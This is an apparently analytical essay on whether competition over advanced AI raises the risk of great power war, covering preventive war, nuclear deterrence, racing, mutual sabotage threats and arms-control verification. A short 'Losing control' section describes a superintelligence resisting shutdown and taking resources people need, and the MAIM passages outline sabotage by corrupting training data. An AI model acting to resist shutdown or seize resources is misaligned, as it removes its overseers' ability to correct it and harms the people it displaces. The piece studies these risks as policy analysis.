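A slow shift in power is much safer than a sudden one. If B's chance of winning fell only from 50% to 45%, peace would be worth up to 4.6 to B, and it would not attack. A high cost of war to B also protects A. In the original example, B would accept losing everything from next year rather than fight if war cost it more than 4.

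This argument holds even if neither side is greedy and B knows exactly what A wants and how strong A will become. B doesn't have to expect an invasion either, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. In 1914 German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it press harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but clearly no one could have enforced that promise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

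AI could make the problem unusually severe, because AI systems that help design their successors might shift power very suddenly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage at more than 50%. If it did, no other state could hold it to a treaty. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the same fear from China's perspective. Its first premise is that China would expect a US monopoly on superintelligence to either bring down its Communist Party or end its status as a great power.

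There are good reasons to doubt that a government would act on this fear. Rendall and colleagues suggest that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that a strike might fail to destroy a rival's AI programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over a research project that looks harmless. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and that there is no obvious moment to attack.

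The first of these reasons is getting weaker. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he doesn't regard it as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues also recall that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be most likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly. War could also start in a more ordinary way, over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Those chips would give governments another reason to fight over the island, on top of the ones they already had.

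### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

The prospect of heavy losses in a war would restrain governments less if nuclear weapons stopped deterring attacks. A country's deterrent works if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to destroy the attacker's cities in response. Some analysts fear that AI could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defence that stops every missile.

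Fearon, writing thirty years later in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this is unlikely. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody could test it beforehand. Better computers would not solve this, because the attacker would still lack information and the defender could keep adding decoys. A defender could also secretly choose its plans at random, keep its control systems off any network, or deliver bombs by some means other than missiles. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

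Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection even a modest nuclear arsenal gives. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He argues that AI-driven economic growth would not give a richer state much more power to conquer such a country. If he is right, the shift in power in his preventive war model would be smaller than many people fear and war would still be enormously destructive, so states would not need to panic about reaching AGI first.

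His argument is strongest against the risk of a deliberate, well-planned first strike and weaker against the risk of one driven by fear. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. A government that wrongly thought its missiles were about to become useless might still use them first. Fearon accepts that rebuilding a threatened deterrent could bring dangers of its own, and that two sides could frighten each other into an attack during an intense crisis. Such an attack is possible because, as his 1995 article explains, neither side can credibly promise to wait if striking first gives a large enough advantage. Powell (2006) later argued that this kind of attack and preventive war share the same basic mechanism.

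Rendall and colleagues raise a more radical objection, suggesting that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison mostly shows that anyone should have little confidence in either answer. It does not make it more likely that AI could disarm such a state, but the uncertainty may not reassure a country whose survival depends on the answer.

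### Would a faster or more open race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments do not know what their rivals can do or how they would respond to pressure. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through this period quickly could therefore reduce the danger. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how an opponent might interpret a blockade or sanctions in a crisis. Rivals whose simulations produced similar results would be less likely to misread each other.

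Kreps's argument requires both speed and openness. She assumes that governments can at least follow one another's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. A hostile race makes this harder, and Kreps recognises that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could put itself at a disadvantage. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade. If those people are right, the period of uncertainty will be fairly short anyway, and there is less to gain by hurrying.

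Openness also has mixed effects. In Fearon's theory, better information helps governments agree on who is stronger, which removes one cause of war. It doesn't solve the commitment problem, because a declining state that can clearly see its rival pulling ahead has more reason to attack. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's capability makes teams less careful. A government that reveals more could therefore reduce the chance of war through miscalculation but increase the chance of an AI disaster.

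AI might eventually ease the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues note that it could help monitor arms control agreements and perhaps let countries make binding promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests better lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, or a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country subjugate others. These ideas would be most useful before anyone had a decisive lead, but the technology for them would be least mature then. A rival would also have to believe that the superintelligence's refusal was genuine and that nobody could train it away.

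### Losing control

The third danger that Rendall and colleagues describe, loss of control, does not require a war. A superintelligence with goals its developers never intended could do terrible harm without hating anyone, simply by taking resources that people need. It would also have a reason to resist shutdown, because it could achieve almost any goal more easily if it kept running.

A race makes this more likely by leaving less time for safety research, which connects the paper to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Officials who think defeat would be intolerable may accept a substantial risk of losing control. If several governments accept that risk, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. Fearon's reassurance about nuclear deterrence does not cover this danger, since missiles that deter a foreign government would not necessarily deter an AI. He says he has no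 considered view on threats from AI systems acting on their own.

### Is there an AI arms race?

Analysts disagree about whether such a race has begun. In 2021 the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that it had not. Scholars usually use "arms race" to describe rivals that expand their military spending or forces unusually fast, and AI was too small a share of defence budgets to qualify. Scharre still worried that competition might lead armed forces to deploy unsafe systems.

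Military budgets now leave out much of the AI investment that matters for military power, because private companies lead the development of the most capable AI. Brundage expects governments to obtain most of their advanced AI systems from these companies. Total AI investment is also a poor measure, because it includes a great deal that has nothing to do with war.

Many American writers and officials take an AI race for granted. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes the United States and China as already in one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

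The evidence about China is much less clear. Rendall and colleagues see no public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story about a Chinese race to superintelligence. Some of these people work for technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China.

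The lack of public evidence counts for less because a government seeking a military advantage has reason to hide its work. Still, it undermines confident claims that China has left the United States no choice but to race. There is competition to build more capable AI, but the case that both governments are in an arms race to superintelligence is weak. That case could become stronger if Beijing believes what Americans say about a race and decides it has to join.

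### When each danger feeds the other

If hostility drives AI races and races increase hostility, each is both a cause and an effect of the other. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can change the balance of power between states, and that even the belief that power is shifting could feed a sense of an arms race and increase the chance of armed conflict. They treat AI as the risk factor and war as one of the things it makes more likely, which is the reverse of Ord's account.

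Both descriptions can be correct, but they assign the same danger to different causes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that existential risk includes the following percentage points:

| How the catastrophe comes about | Risk |
|---|---|
| Hostile governments race and lose control of AI | 1.0 |
| An AI race leads to a great power war | 0.5 |
| A great power war starts for other reasons | 0.3 |
| Companies race and lose control of AI | 0.7 |

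Removing great power war and the fear of it would eliminate the first three rows, or 1.8 points. Removing AI races would eliminate the first, second and fourth, or 2.2 points. The two contributions overlap, as the values of Ord's buttons do, because removing either factor would eliminate the 1.5 points in the first two rows.

The loop also complicates Ord's comparison between a factor's present level and its lowest achievable level. While governments race for a technology that each thinks could leave it defenceless, diplomats may be unable to reduce the fear of war very far. An agreement on AI that removed this pressure might make much lower tension achievable. The estimated contribution of great power war would then rise, even though the world had become safer, because governments could remove more hostility.

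## Racing, deterrence or agreement: what governments are advised to do

Governments that fear a rival's progress in AI hear conflicting advice. Some advisers tell them to build the most powerful systems first, others to threaten sabotage against any rival that comes close to doing so, and others to agree with their rivals to hold back. Each policy affects both the chance of a great power war and the danger of building AI in haste, and may reduce one while increasing the other.

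*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* starts from a guess that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and assumes that each further year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. A race that brought superintelligence forward by five years would then add five percentage points of risk. That is about three times what Ord attributes to great power war, so even abolishing such war would not offset this. But both inputs are guesses, and safety research may not progress so steadily.

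### The case for racing

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. At the end of that year, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea had not yet had much influence on American policy, which aimed at a general technological lead over China. A country can pursue such a lead without trying to build superintelligence first. By mid-2025 the US government's AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI*.

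Supporters of a race believe that someone could build AGI soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, and that a rival is already trying to build it or soon will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world would be at stake. An authoritarian government with that much power might abolish elections everywhere and make its rule permanent. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes that outcome as well as extinction.

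Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a cautious government could still decide to race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will prefer to race and accept the 10% risk. But if China also had a 10% chance of losing control, American restraint would cut humanity's overall risk of losing control from 10% to 2%.

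Supporters also argue that slowing down would do little for safety, because researchers need advanced systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests that show when a system has become too dangerous, and these are of little use to a government that cannot risk stopping.

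Clare finds a similar difficulty with disarmament. A government that cut its forces unilaterally might make war less likely, but if war came anyway, the wrong side would be more likely to win. For example, he argues that if the rise of fascism was inevitable, more military spending by Britain and the United States before the Second World War was probably good for the long-term future, even if it made war more likely.

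Clare thought this concern was usually too small to change the answer, because he put the chance of permanent totalitarian rule after a great power war at 1 in 10,000. In the earlier example of his model, a war raised the risk from new weapons from 0.18% to 1.5%. Cutting the chance of war from 35% to 34% would then remove about 0.013 percentage points of risk. That gain would be cancelled only if permanent totalitarian rule after a war became about five times as likely.

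Advanced AI could easily have that effect. Clare himself mentions better surveillance and AI rulers that never die. If superintelligence gave one country a decisive advantage, that country might be able to take over without a war. His estimate is therefore a weak argument against racing. Stronger arguments are that racing may not make the wrong side less likely to win, and that racing to find out could be dangerous.

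### Why a race could provoke an attack

Katzke and Futerman accept the beliefs that make racing attractive and argue that the same beliefs make it extremely dangerous. Their argument about war goes as follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons.
2. Governments understand this, and they care above all about survival.
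3. A government that is falling behind therefore sees its rival's project as a threat to its existence.
4. It has to act before the project succeeds, because afterwards it will be unable to resist.
5. It may choose a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping that neither side will let the conflict become a nuclear war.

The leader could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then they would not be racing. It could try to hide the project, but satellites and spies would probably detect the data centres and their electricity use. Soviet spies obtained important information even from the Manhattan Project. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but only if the race was so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

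The United States would also lose much of its lead if Chinese spies could steal its system, but preventing theft would make an attack look more attractive to China. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require a very sudden jump in AI ability, which is when the system would be hardest to control. Even if the project stayed under control, the few people running it would have enough power to stage a coup and destroy the democracy it was supposed to defend.

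The weakest step in the argument is from fear to attack, since the rival has nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly started a direct military conflict, but players in a game have much less to lose. A supporter of racing could also reply that China may be unconcerned now but alarmed in three years, so the United States should move quickly before China becomes alarmed. That plan depends on China not noticing, which is less likely now that a recommendation to Congress has been published.

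### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect an American Manhattan Project for AI to alarm China, and they want to use this reaction to create stability. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to achieving dominance or escaping control. A government that expected its project to be sabotaged would have less reason to rush.

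Sabotage would start quietly, with spies finding out what a rival was doing. Hackers or insiders could then corrupt the data or software used to train an AI, so that the finished system worked badly. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the centre itself. The top rung of this "escalation ladder" is threatening targets unrelated to AI.

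Hendrycks and colleagues think that great powers are already close to this situation, because large AI projects are hard to defend. Putting a data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not prevent hacking. To stop sabotage from leading to war, they want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to different threats and to build large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary AI services.

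### Would the threat keep the peace?

Critics doubt that governments could agree on what should trigger sabotage. Everyone knows when a nuclear attack has begun, but Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no equally clear red line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that rivals would need to detect a dangerous level of ability early enough to stop anyone from going further.

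In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the red line should be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They also think some vagueness is acceptable, noting that the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to take months or years.

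The proposed line is clear in principle but probably not in practice. AI systems already do much of the engineering that produces new AI, as Rendall and colleagues note, and people could withdraw from the rest of the work gradually. A rival would have to judge from outside how much human involvement remained, and bad intelligence might lead it to attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but say any race to superintelligence creates it, whether or not governments adopt their policy. This is a good reply to advocates of racing but less convincing to those who want an agreement that doesn't rely on attacks.

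The risk of escalation is harder to dismiss. Bombing data centres would drastically change relations between the United States and China, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that even sabotage has usually happened during wars. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that better computer security could make the milder options useless and leave missiles as the only credible threat. They also note that the policy works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it. A government that has not understood the threat may cross the line without realising.

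Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, suggest that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A government would lose its programme whether it obeyed or was sabotaged for refusing, so it may as well refuse. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still be useful, since it would slow the rival, force it to spend money on protection and push it towards less risky methods. This makes the policy sound more like a long campaign of attacks against a nuclear power than like deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons.

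If the threat worked, it would give researchers more time and so reduce the danger from haste. It would not stop progress permanently, because better algorithms could eventually let people build dangerous systems without huge data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether sabotage threats or an unrestricted race would be more likely to lead to nuclear war, and nobody else seems to have good evidence either way.

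### Agreeing not to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that great powers should try to cooperate, even if they care only about their own interests. Racing makes several disasters more likely, and ensuring that AI obeys its developers would prevent only some of them. For example, it would not stop a frightened rival from starting a preventive war. Winning the race may also bring less than expected, because a country might need a huge lead to dominate its rivals and would struggle to keep one while spies could steal its AI systems.

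The table shows the payoff to one state from each outcome, according to the usual case for racing and to two papers that oppose it.

| Outcome | Usual case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the usual argument for racing, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states race and get a payoff of 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. Restraint is better whenever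 *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs give a much less reassuring result. Restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. They also argue that cooperation has further benefits, such as shared safety research. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. The numbers only illustrate an order of preference, but the gap between 11% and 50% shows that the confidence a state needs depends heavily on how dangerous its leaders think a race would be.

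Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also stress that *p* isn't fixed. A government that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join, while one that holds back can offer cooperation or apply pressure. They don't think a real race to AGI has begun, so a government could still make matters worse by starting one.

### Checking that a rival complies

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would keep a voluntary promise to stop. Armed forces want many of the abilities that make AI dangerous, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. An agreement therefore needs a way to verify that the other side is complying.

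Inspections can reveal too little to build trust or so much that they help an enemy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and when neither the armed forces nor the economy depends on that technology. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition. They argue that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody would depend on it before it existed.

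Their argument is more convincing about finding large data centres than about knowing what happens inside them. A company could use the same building to train a better chatbot or an AI that designs its own successor. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting a trusted AI inspect the code and report only whether the project follows the rules. Chips could also transmit their approximate location, which would make smuggling harder. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that these methods would help less if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

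The two papers that favour agreement differ on enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of starting a disastrous race may be enough to stop states from cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want penalties that make cheating unattractive, perhaps severe economic sanctions, but admit that there are few concrete proposals. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals would accept inspections only under the threat of sabotage. If they are right, deterrence may be a step towards agreement, though one failed threat could destroy the trust that an agreement needs.

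### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks between the US and China have made some progress, mostly on avoiding accidents and misunderstandings. The two governments held their first AI dialogue under Trump and Xi in September 2026, just before the leaders met in Washington, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the summit, they agreed to hold another exchange by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

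In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This would presumably cover a nuclear launch. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes.

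These steps could make accidental war less likely. A working channel might help one government convince the other that an AI malfunction was not an attack. But nothing announced so far limits how quickly either country develops AI or requires it to test systems before using them, so the danger from haste remains. A promise about human control would also be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot readily tell whether an officer is making a decision or just approving a machine's recommendation.

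### Who uses Ord's argument

Ord's argument has had some direct influence on this advice. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites *The Precipice* when it discusses war, and concludes that governments should maintain friendly relations or pursue strategies that need a lot of cooperation "while peace lasts". One such strategy is to delay dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. If tension is likely to rise, waiting for a better moment to negotiate could be a serious mistake.

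Other writers reach similar conclusions without relying on Ord. Katzke and Futerman, who do not cite him, argue from theories about how states seek security. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* draws on the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead and expanded their own arsenal. It warns that the same mistake about AI could block international agreements, which would increase suspicion and speed up the race.

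Founders Pledge applies this kind of reasoning to philanthropy. Its researchers quote the philosopher William MacAskill, who believes that most of the risk humanity faces comes from scenarios involving a hot or cold war between great powers. They find that donors give little money specifically to reduce the extreme risks of technological competition, and suggest that donors could fund better assessments of foreign threats or research into safety culture in government agencies.

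Its biggest concern is whether the money would achieve anything. States have strong incentives to compete, and people within them often benefit from encouraging competition. But some of the projects that Founders Pledge suggests could help even if the rivalry continued. An agency with a better safety culture might refuse to deploy an unreliable AI system even during a race, and the United States might decide it does not need to race if it understood China's plans more accurately.
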